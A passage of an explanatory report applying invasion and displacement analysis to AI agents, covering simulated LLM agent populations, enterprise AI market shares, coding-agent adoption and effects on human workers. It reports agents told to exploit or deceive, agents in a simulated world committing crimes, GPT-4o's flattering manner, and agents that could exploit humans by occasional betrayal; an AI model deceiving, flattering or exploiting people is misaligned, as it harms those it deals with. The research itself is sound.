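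In an earlier study, from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes used the Donor Game, in which players decide whether to give something up for others and can consider the others' reputations. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 Mini was later the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, so a provider's rank in one game and model generation may not hold in the next.

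#### Hundreds of agents in groups

Willis and colleagues reached a less hopeful result in their 2026 study of 512 simulated users. Each user chose one of six models and told it to behave either collectively or exploitatively. In the first version of the study, from February, the 64 most successful users in each generation kept their choices. The rest copied others in proportion to payoff, with a 10% chance of a random change. This copying rule differs from the pairwise comparison described earlier.

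In one of the three games, each player could keep a unit of money or pay it into a fund, which the game doubled and divided among the group. A contributor got back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, but about 0.03 in a group of 64. Users who told Claude Haiku 4.5 to exploit others became the largest type in all 100 runs at both group sizes. In groups of 64, exploitative agents came out ahead in every run of all three games. Collective agents did so only when groups of four shared a resource that could run out.

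This seems to contradict the two-player studies, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection rule or the population size explains the difference. The game itself is another likely reason. A cooperator in a two-player game can stop cooperating with the one opponent who betrayed it, but in a group game, withholding a contribution also punishes everyone who contributed. Many deployed agents will be in the group situation, for example when they share a limited online service.

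Willis and colleagues also found that newer models tended to produce worse results for the group when their users put individual gain first. Groups of exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 agents earned the minimum possible in the fund game, while the older DeepSeek R1 still cooperated enough to do well. Part of this difference may be because newer models follow instructions better, including instructions to exploit. Mistral 7b, one of the weaker models, behaved almost the same whichever attitude the user asked for, while Claude's collective agents were the only ones to get the best possible result from the shared resource at every group size.

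Each of the twelve combinations of model and attitude began with about 8% of users, so these simulations also did not test invasion from rarity. In groups of four, no type reached the study's 75% mark within 200 generations, so the winners reported for those groups were only the largest types at the end.

#### Agents that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponent's program before playing. One type aimed only to maximise its score, one to do so without deceit or exploitation, and one to deceive where that helped. Each pairing played ten matches in a row, and the agents rewrote their programs between matches. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times to fill a payoff matrix.

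They then used replicator dynamics, which describes selection in a population so large that chance no longer matters. If xᵢ is type i's share of the population, its share changes at the rate:

xᵢ × (type i's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

The Moran process approaches this equation as the population grows. *Discrete Event Population Updates* shows this in a population of 10,000 agents, where neither type took over and the shares settled at the values the equation predicts.

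In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types were stable once common, so the starting mix determined the outcome. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that make the other player lose points, the pure score maximisers took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation lasted in the first game because strategies like Tit for Tat are easy to write. The same three types fared differently in two games that both reward cooperation, which is a reason to test a new agent in several tasks that resemble its real work.

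### How far to trust a simulated population

In most of these studies, the agent types are defined by their prompts. This design would suit a market where users choose between instructions, but it doesn't show whether one company's agent would displace another's. Zúñiga Bolívar's Gemini agents played only other Gemini agents, so the results show which attitude would spread among Gemini users. To predict whether a new product would displace its rivals, the payoff matrix has to include matches between them.

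Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of the outcome. But when aggressors started with eight of 12 places and no noise, their wins ranged from 12% to 36% across the four models with the Default prompt, and from 12% to 59% across the three prompts for Claude alone. Retailers will write their own prompts, so a developer should test the range that retailers are likely to use.

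Averaging over 25 strategies can hide a strategy that would spread. Willis and colleagues drew a new strategy for each match to prevent selection among strategies with the same attitude, but real users would copy the best one. If three of the 25 aggressive strategies do very well against cooperators, those three could invade a market even though the average aggressive strategy can't. A developer can check for this by treating each strategy as a separate type.

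The 500 runs in each condition reduce the effect of luck in the Moran process, but they also make the results look more precise than they are, because every run uses the same 75 strategies. In the first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's study, two of the strategy sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro were incomplete, with 21 and 7 strategies. Completing them changed the most frequent winner in one condition from neutral to cooperative. In the study of Chinese models, converting eight of each 75 strategies with a different model changed the most frequent winner in five of twelve conditions, though the share of aggressive wins changed by at most four percentage points. Generating several independent sets of strategies and checking how often each lead reverses would measure the uncertainty better.

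Agents that learn during deployment are harder to fit into a payoff matrix, because their payoffs change as the population does. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated 200,000 simple learning agents (not language models). Some adjusted their behaviour using only their own payoffs, while others also anticipated how their opponents would learn. Anticipation made cooperation more likely in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays only if both players attempt it, but delayed cooperation in a game like that of the Hawks and Mice. Both kinds of learner had the same payoffs, so a matrix of fixed payoffs could not have predicted the difference. A developer whose agent keeps learning should repeat the matches after the agent has spent time with each population.

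Even agents that don't learn behave differently with different opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other but cooperated in about 30% of rounds with cooperative opponents. A matrix of pairwise results captures this difference, but not the effects of gossip, shared rules or a third agent's example.

Longer simulations with many agents might capture them. Emergence AI runs Emergence World, a platform where agents based on common language models live together for weeks or months, with access to live news and weather. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported that some of the agents had gone on crime sprees. To find out whether an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours, a developer could place it in one town with copies of itself and in another with rival models. Each town has a single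 shared history, so it counts as one observation however many decisions its agents make. With only one run of each town, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the neighbours from that of an early accident that changed everything after it.

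## Estimating spread and displacement from usage records

Once an agent is on sale, the analyst can estimate its growth from customer records, such as invoices, token counts and signed code changes, instead of inferring it from simulated matches. The analyst calculates the growth rate by tracking the ratio between two types' shares.

### The slope of the log ratio

Suppose the newcomer grows at a rate g₁ and the older agent at a rate g₂. Then:

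ln(newcomer's share ÷ older agent's share) = starting value + (g₁ − g₂) × time

The analyst divides the newcomer's share by the older agent's share, plots the natural log of this ratio against time, and fits a straight line. The size of the market cancels out because it divides both shares. The slope estimates how much faster the newcomer grows than the older agent. While the newcomer is rare and the older agent is the resident, this slope is the invasion fitness. In an invented example, a new customer-service agent goes from 1% of calls to 3% in six months while the older one goes from 80% to 78%. The log ratio rises from −4.38 to −3.26, a slope of 0.19 a month.

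Epidemiologists use the same method to track virus variants. If a variant's log ratio to the older strains rises by 0.1 a day, it goes from 1% of cases to half of them in 46 days. The Alpha variant of the coronavirus kept gaining on older strains in England during the lockdown of November 2020, even as total cases fell. Doubling the amount of testing doesn't change the estimate, because it doubles both counts. If laboratories detect the new variant only half as often as the older strains, the line shifts down but keeps its slope. The slope is wrong only if the detection rate of one changes relative to the other's.

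The estimate is least precise when the newcomer is rare, which is when it matters most. If 5 customers in a survey use the newcomer and 400 use the older agent, the standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/5 + 1/400) = 0.45, so the true ratio could easily be twice or half the observed one.

A straight line means that the newcomer's advantage stays the same as it spreads, which would end in displacement. If the two types are heading for coexistence, the line flattens as they approach their stable shares. It also flattens if the older agent's maker improves it.

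### Enterprise spending on language models

The best-known figures on competition between AI companies are each company's share of business spending on access to language models. The last row of the table is calculated from the published shares.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 7% | – | 21% | 9% |
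| ln(Anthropic ÷ OpenAI) | −1.43 | −0.35 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The fitted slope from 2023 to 2025 is 0.91 a year, so the ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. With only three points, the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 2.1, and this doesn't account for errors in the shares themselves.

The figures for 2023 and 2025 come from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), the annual report of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. With help from an outside research firm, Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025 about how much of their AI work ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the scale of each application and checked them against published accounts, so the shares are estimates of spending rather than invoice totals. Willison (2024) quotes the 2024 figures from Menlo's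 previous report. According to the Chinese news article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), the newest figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) and are based on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers.

Andreessen Horowitz, Menlo's main rival in this field, has the opposite interest because it is an investor in OpenAI. It surveyed 100 executives at very large companies, and Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, roughly twice Menlo's figure from two months earlier. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, attributes part of the gap to differences in what the surveys measure and notes that the rest favors each publisher's own investments. The samples also differ because Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that make coding tools, which use Anthropic's models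 heavily.

Both surveys nevertheless found Anthropic gaining on OpenAI up to the end of 2025. If Menlo overstates Anthropic's position by the same factor every year, the slope is still correct, so it is more reliable than the shares.

### A falling share in a growing market

OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell by nearly half between 2023 and 2025, but the amount spent on its models did not fall. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that businesses spent $3.5 billion on model access in late 2024, and Tully and colleagues put the figure for 2025 at $12.5 billion. Based on these totals and the published shares, spending on OpenAI's models rose from about $1.2 billion (34%) to $3.4 billion (27%), while spending on Anthropic's rose from $0.8 billion to $5 billion.

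OpenAI's business almost tripled, so it was not displaced. A type whose share falls still grows if the market's growth factor exceeds the old share divided by the new one. Google's share fell from 21% to 9%, so its revenue shrank only if the market grew less than 2.3-fold. Menlo Ventures doesn't give a growth figure for model access alone, but it estimates that all business spending on deployed AI grew 5.4-fold, so Google's revenue probably grew.

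Some types can lose ground even when the market is growing. By the same estimate, 55% of the added spending came from new budgets and the rest from existing budgets for software and labour. The types that lose ground may therefore be older software or human staff, which don't appear in a table of AI companies.

### What happens when a new model arrives

Annual surveys are too coarse to show whose customers a newcomer takes. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses OpenRouter's daily token counts for 249 models between January and April 2025 to compare the usage of likely rivals before and after three releases.

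Customers quickly adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new version rose, but use of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every model in its comparison group, but use of those models didn't fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro also spread without an obvious decline in the use of other models. Fradkin concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor and that the two Google releases expanded the market.

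The evidence for replacement is stronger than the evidence for expansion. Total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold during the three months, so a rival whose token count stayed level would have lost four-fifths of its share. A rival can lose customers to a newcomer and still have a level token count, because new customers take their place. Fradkin's method also assumes that a release doesn't bring people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. If developers who had been buying Google's models directly came to OpenRouter to try the new one, the market would appear to expand even though they had only changed where they bought access. An analyst could reduce the first problem by fitting log ratios, and the second by checking how many of the newcomer's users had accounts before the release.

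A new model can quickly replace an older one from the same company. In a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, Menlo Ventures found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of Anthropic's users fell from 83% to 16% within a month of the Claude 4 release. The log ratio of its share to that of all other Anthropic models fell by 3.2 in that month, while the log ratio between Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares changed by 0.91 a year. Over the previous year, far more respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same company (66%) than had changed company (11%), and 23% had not switched.

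Many customers also use several models instead of choosing one. Fradkin found that two coding apps and two chat apps each ran on a mix of models, although each individual user might rely on only one. Wang and colleagues have firmer evidence from a survey of large companies, in which 81% were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Costa argues that companies add suppliers instead of replacing them because each supplier is better at different tasks, which in ecological terms means that the suppliers' niches overlap only partly.

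Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports spending data from US businesses that use the payment company Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both companies.

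Companies that pay for two agents may rely on one more than the other. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, found that 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's platform for building agents made it their main one, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. A supplier that is the second choice for most of its customers could lose much of its business if those customers decided to use only one.

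### Which users stay

Retention records show how quickly a newcomer loses users. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Three of its five authors work for OpenRouter and two for Andreessen Horowitz, so they all have a stake in the market they describe.

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month in which they started and checked how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their account, a new model is sometimes the first to solve a particular problem, and the users who had that problem build their systems around it and stop looking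 for alternatives. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal group, although Fradkin had found that Gemini 2.0 Flash spread very fast.

Loyal early users slow displacement but can't prevent it on their own. If a model lost users at a constant rate and kept 40% after five months, it would lose about 17% of them a month and would need to recruit at least that many to avoid shrinking. In practice the losses slow down, since the least committed users leave first. Coexistence would require a model to recover after becoming rare. The closest thing to this in the records is a "boomerang" pattern, in which some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later. This shows that individual users returned, but not that a model recovered after losing nearly all its users.

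The explanation is also hard to separate from the effect of who tries a model in its first weeks. These early users may be professional developers with large projects, who would have stayed longer with any model they chose.

### Coding agents on GitHub

Software projects offer an unusually public record of agent use, because many coding agents label the changes they make. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 active projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for traces of 63 agents. These traces include instruction files written for an agent and lines that name one as co-author of a change. By February 2026, between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had adopted at least one agent. The same group had earlier estimated 15% to 20%.

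This measures the spread of coding agents as a group. Adoption doesn't mean that agents do most of the work, since the median share of changes made with an agent's help was 6.7% among projects with signed changes. Agent files appeared in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest tenth, so part of the growth may come from new projects that start with an agent rather than from old ones that adopt one. One decision can also count as many adoptions. For example, all 48 sampled projects from ioBroker, a home-automation organisation, had adopted agents.

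To learn whether the agents coexist, the analyst needs to know which ones work on the same project. In a separate sample of repositories, 8.3% had received proposed changes from two or more of five coding agents, so agents can share a project, but sharing was uncommon. Agents that rarely share a project may still coexist across GitHub, since different teams may settle on different agents. To distinguish coexistence from slow displacement, the analyst would have to follow the same projects over time and count how many switch in each direction.

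Counting traces is a poor way to rank the agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 count of 4.4 million traces for OpenAI's Codex and 3.0 million for Claude Code. But almost all the Codex traces are branch names and labels on proposed changes, and one proposal can carry both. Most of the Claude Code traces are signatures on individual changes, and a single proposal may contain dozens of those. This mismatch would not affect the slope of the log ratio as long as neither agent changed how it leaves traces, but an update that turned signatures off by default would distort the slope.

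### What can distort the slope

Launch spikes cause the largest errors, because people trying a new agent out of curiosity can be mistaken for lasting growth. Suppose a newcomer goes from 0.1% to 5% of usage in its first two weeks and then stays there. A line fitted to the log-odds of its share over those two weeks would predict a share of 73% two weeks later. The three releases Fradkin studied suggest leaving out roughly the first month. Retention figures then show how many of the early users stayed.

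Free or subsidised use has a similar effect but can last longer. The first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter was free but capped each developer's use, so the early records reflect neither what customers would pay nor how much they wanted. In August 2025, as Costa recounts, the US government licensed assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for between $0.47 and $1 per agency. Counting customers makes these licences look like major wins for all three companies, even though they bring in almost no revenue.

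Price cuts can make the estimated trend positive in tokens but negative in spending. Between September 2025 and September 2026, open-source models' share of the tokens US businesses used rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, according to 岳. Calculated from those shares, the log ratio of open to closed models rose by 0.64 in tokens and fell by 0.43 in spending. The results are consistent because the average price of open models fell by about two-thirds, to $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models.

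Shares can also change because the market's mix of tasks changes. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 54% of spending on models for coding in 2025. Suppose, hypothetically, that it had 20% of all other spending and that coding grew from a fifth of the market to three-fifths. Its total share would rise from 27% to 40% without any customer changing supplier. Fitting a separate slope for each task corrects for this.

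Bundling and default settings give an agent users who didn't choose it. If a supplier adds an agent to office software that companies already buy, the agent's user count jumps that day. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of large companies preferred products from established suppliers when available, partly because they are easier to buy and connect. This advantage belongs in the growth rate, but it may disappear if a regulator or a rival ends the arrangement. Records of active use, or of users who changed the default, help separate preference from inertia.

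Some use never reaches the records. OpenRouter's data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, and developers can delete the traces of coding agents. Costa cites a company whose employees spent $120,000 a year on AI with their own cards, so none of that spending appeared on any supplier's dashboard. Hidden use biases the slope only if it grows faster for one type than for another, which is likely when one agent spreads through individual employees and its rival through central contracts.

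Finally, a provider can retire a type. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Usage records for that week would show a complete displacement, but users had not chosen to switch. Many protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer and more flattering manner, and OpenAI restored it within days for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, since people on the free plan couldn't choose it.

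An analyst should end a model's usage series on the day its provider withdraws it or restricts access, just as a medical researcher ends follow-up for a patient who moves away during a trial. The decline in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use on OpenRouter is better evidence of displacement than a drop after such a change, because customers left while the model was still available. The return of GPT-4o gave analysts a rare chance to see whether a displaced type could regain users, though only among people who paid.

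### Testing a forecast on later data

A fair test requires the forecaster to write down the agent types, the measure, the date and a range of outcomes before the new figures appear. The forecast should then be more accurate than the simplest alternative, that shares will stay the same.

The table uses Menlo's figures to test forecasts in hindsight. It extends the 2023–2025 slopes by ten months from the November 2025 shares and compares the resulting forecasts with the September 2026 shares. The slopes and forecasts are calculated from the published shares.

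| Ratio | Slope per year | Ratio in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to OpenAI | 0.91 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Google to OpenAI | 0.86 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic to all others | 0.79 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The first forecast has the right direction but is much too high, and assuming no change would have been more accurate. The second has the wrong direction. Google had been gaining on OpenAI almost as fast as Anthropic had, but then lost more than half its share in ten months. The third is nearly exact, with a forecast share of 56% against a reported 55%. Anthropic kept growing at about the same rate relative to the whole market, but its gains now came from Google and smaller suppliers, while OpenAI recovered slightly.

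The third comparison fits the theory best, because invasion fitness measures growth against all the residents together. But only one of the three comparisons worked, which is weak support, particularly since anyone who already knew the 2026 figures could have picked that one. Anthropic was also already the largest supplier by 2025, so the test covers the later stages of a takeover rather than growth from rarity.

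Nobody appears to have published a forecast that calculates a deployed agent's growth when rare and then checks it against later usage. The nearest equivalents are predictions about companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that executives in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected 53% of their 2026 spending to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google. The fair test of these buyers' expectations is Andreessen Horowitz's next survey, since Menlo's survey differs too much in method.

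Kharazian predicts that SpaceXAI, whose share of paying businesses on Ramp rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October 2026, will soon turn the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic into a three-way race. The prediction has no number or date, but both can be estimated from the log ratio of SpaceXAI's share to Anthropic's. The log ratio rose by 0.40 that month, and at that pace SpaceXAI would catch up with Anthropic in about five months, around March 2027. It will probably take longer, because a single month of growth so soon after a surge tends to overstate the later pace.

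## When the existing strategies are run by people

AI companies' usage records leave out the staff who did the work before AI agents. Invasion analysis treats the staff's way of working as another resident type. The same tests apply, but people can respond to a newcomer in more ways than software can.

What happens to a strategy can also differ from what happens to the people who use it. Suppose an agent takes over all of a retailer's refund calls. The human-run strategy has been displaced from those calls, but one former refund clerk may now earn more supervising the agent while another is out of work. Staff can also be worse off without being displaced, if they have to accept lower pay to keep the calls. The analyst therefore has to track the people separately from the calls.

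### How people respond to a newcomer

Staff can copy what makes the agent successful, such as its quick summaries of a customer's history. They can also delegate part of each call to an agent, which creates a third type, assisted staff. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Assisted staff might therefore displace unassisted staff and later lose to agents working alone, at least on tasks where the agents are better. The study compared performance, not cost, and its results varied by task, with larger gains in creating content and losses in making decisions.

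People can leave for other work, though often not easily. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need new jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining.

People can also change the rules. A law that gave every caller the right to speak to a person would change the market for all agents at once. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) simulated people and AI systems that benefit each other under different levels of governance. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination by one side, weak benefits or stunted development. These results depend on the benefits and penalties that Chakraborty built into the model, so we can't use them to predict the effect of a particular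 law.

Finally, people pay for the invader, as customers, employers and investors. Once agents are common, they could lose some of this money if they put many of their customers out of work. Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI population growth includes the effect of each population on the other.

### A firm's choice between staff and agents

A firm that wants to minimise its costs will give a type of case to an agent if:

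agent's price + supervision + (agent's error rate × cost of an error) < staff cost + (staff error rate × cost of an error)

The agent's error rate counts only the errors that remain after supervision. If this condition holds and the saving also covers the cost of switching, the agent can invade that type of case. The table applies the condition to an invented customer-service desk.

| Per call | Routine, staff | Routine, agent | Difficult, staff | Difficult, agent |
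|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost or agent's price | $4.00 | $0.50 | $12.00 | $1.00 |
| Supervision | – | $0.50 | – | $4.00 |
| Error rate | 2% | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| Cost of an error | $20 | $20 | $200 | $200 |
| Average cost of errors | $0.40 | $0.80 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| Total | $4.40 | $1.80 | $22.00 | $35.00 |

The agent invades routine calls even though it makes twice as many mistakes on them as the staff do. It can't invade difficult calls even if its maker gives it away. At its current price, it would need an error rate below 8.5% on difficult calls to invade them.

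If four-fifths of the calls are routine, an average call costs $7.92 with staff and $8.44 with the agent. The agent can still invade, because a retailer that sorts its calls and gives the agent only the routine ones pays an average of $5.84. Sorting well therefore saves $2.08 per call compared with using only staff, but it may be hard. Yasseri and colleagues cite research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on the "jagged technological frontier", which found that AI can improve people's work on tasks within its abilities and worsen it on tasks beyond them.

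The agent now answers 80% of the calls, but the staff's workload falls by only half. Difficult calls take them three times as long as routine ones, and they also supervise the agent.

### Software and people in financial markets

Financial trading has the longest record of software competing with people. In 2001, Das, Hanson and two colleagues at IBM ran the first laboratory markets that mixed the two, and reported the results that year in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*. In a continuous double auction, as on most stock exchanges, buyers and sellers can announce a price or accept someone else's at any time.

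Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government, describes six experiments, each with equal numbers of people and software agents. The agents earned 10,381 points on average and the people 7,358. The researchers also measured efficiency, on a scale where each group would have scored 100% if every trade had taken place at the theoretical equilibrium price. The agents scored 102.6% and the people 87.6%.

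Earlier markets made up only of people, or only of agents, had come close to 100%. The agents' score above 100% must therefore have come at the people's expense, and the agents could not have sustained it once the people were gone. The experiments also didn't test whether agents could invade when rare, because agents made up half of each market.

Later experiments showed that the result depended on how orders arrived. De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, again found that agents outperformed people in markets like IBM's, where all traders received new orders at once. Foresight's reviewers then ran ten sessions, each with six people and six agents, in which orders arrived gradually. The people captured 95% of their maximum profit and the agents 90%. When many orders arrive at once, the fastest trader has an advantage. Agents usually reacted within two seconds, while people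 took about five.

Results also depend on whether people know that programs are present. Foresight describes 18 sessions run by Grossklags and Schmidt, who added simple trading programs to some markets. Markets were more efficient when people knew about the programs. When people weren't told, markets with programs were less efficient than markets without them.

Software spread through real markets regardless. By 2011, according to Foresight, common estimates put its share of trades on major European and US stock exchanges at between 30% and 70%. These figures measure how trades are carried out, not who chose the strategy. If a fund manager uses an algorithm to place the same orders a broker used to place, software's share of trades rises even though the investment strategy hasn't changed.

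#### Crowding and coexistence

Market ecology studies the strategies themselves. *Market force, ecology and evolution* (Farmer, 2002) describes how traders who exploit a pattern in prices weaken that pattern, and proposes a map, like a food web, of who profits from whom. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy the stock when it seems cheap, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell mostly at random. The capital invested in a strategy is its population. Traders reinvest their profits, so a strategy's rate of return is also its growth rate.

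All three strategies earn the same return, 2.05% a year, when noise traders hold about 43% of the capital, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. The table shows how the return of each row's strategy changes near that point when capital is added to each column's strategy.

| Effect on the return of | Noise traders' capital | Value investors' capital | Trend followers' capital |
|---|---|---|---|
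| Noise traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

As each strategy grows, it lowers its own return and raises the returns of the other two, which favours coexistence. Crowding affects trend followers more than twenty times as strongly as it does noise traders. The relationships also change with each strategy's share of the capital. When value investors hold 55%, additional trend followers reduce value investors' returns while still profiting from them, much as a predator does from its prey.

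A software agent that copied a profitable human strategy would therefore earn less as more capital followed that strategy. People using the same strategy would also earn less, though people using other strategies might benefit.

Measuring these growth rates takes a long time because luck strongly affects returns. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's average return by how much its returns vary. Scholl and colleagues calculate that confirming an advantage of 0.1 in this ratio, about a fifth of the US stock market's ratio, would take roughly 400 years. After 200 simulated years, the strategies' shares of capital were often still more than 20% away from equilibrium. A retailer can learn much faster because a busy support desk produces thousands of results a week.

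### When a few agents change how people behave

Classical game theory assumes that all players have the same kind of psychology. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that this assumption does not hold between people and AI, and uses evolutionary game theory instead.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* applies that approach to 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who divide sums of money. A proposer offers either half of the sum or a tenth. A receiver either accepts any offer or rejects anything below half, and if the receiver rejects, neither side gets anything. People copy others in their own role, both successful people and the fixed agents.

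If people pay little attention to payoffs, a single agent that rejects low offers eventually makes almost everyone fair. If they respond strongly to payoffs, it takes 58 such agents. Agents that offer everyone half have no effect in that case, because receivers who accept anything benefit from the generous offers too. About eight agents are enough if they offer half only to receivers who would reject a lower offer, assuming the agents can always identify those receivers.

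These thresholds describe the very long run, and the payoff rule gives higher ones. With 58 agents that reject low offers and human receivers who all accept them, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair one 0.50, so a small group of fair proposers would become rarer. Fair proposers can spread when rare only if there are more than 80 agents that reject low offers, or more than 25 of the selective proposers (both calculated from the published payoffs). With fewer agents, fairness could take over only through a run of luck too unlikely to plan on.

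Experiments with people give mixed results. Yasseri and colleagues describe a "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots drew more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when participants learned that their partners were bots.

Conversation may remove the penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human partner. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one programmed agent played ten rounds of a game with a shared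 fund. The group's behaviour predicted how much participants cooperated, but their belief about whether the agent was human or AI did not. Participants saw only anonymous group results, so they couldn't single the agent out.

In the chat experiment, people tended to return a human partner's good or bad treatment but to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. This makes them exploitable, like the Mice in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, because an agent that occasionally betrayed them could earn more than one that always cooperated. GPT-5.2 rarely betrayed anyone first, so the experiment can't show how long people would tolerate betrayal.

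Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how many AI agents it takes to change a human convention. Yasseri and colleagues cite evidence that a committed minority can change a convention in groups of people, and that something similar happens in groups of language models, but they note that mixed groups need their own experiments.

Withdrawing the agents may not restore the old behaviour. In a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues, pairs of people steered robotic vehicles remotely and had to give way to each other. Automatic steering assistance made them less likely to return a concession, even after the researchers switched it off. An analyst testing whether a human-run strategy could recover should therefore study people who have already worked with the agent.

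Agents may also do worse without people. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), AI agents performed about 0.6 standard deviations better in mixed groups than in AI-only groups, while people did about equally well with or without AI in the group. A trial in a mixed group could therefore overestimate how well an agent would perform after displacing the people.

### Fewer hires instead of lay-offs

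A workforce can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join, and the growth rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 support staff and 2% leave each month. If it stops replacing them, about 620 remain after two years without any dismissals. Dismissing 380 people at once would bring it to the same number immediately. Dismissals appear in lay-off records, while a hiring freeze shows up first as fewer job advertisements and mainly harms people who would otherwise have got the jobs.

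Recent US figures look more like a hiring freeze. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (cited in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report's researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The fall is only about 2% of white-collar jobs, so ordinary departures could easily account for it.

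In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the wider economy. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports a similar pattern among new graduates. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for those in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

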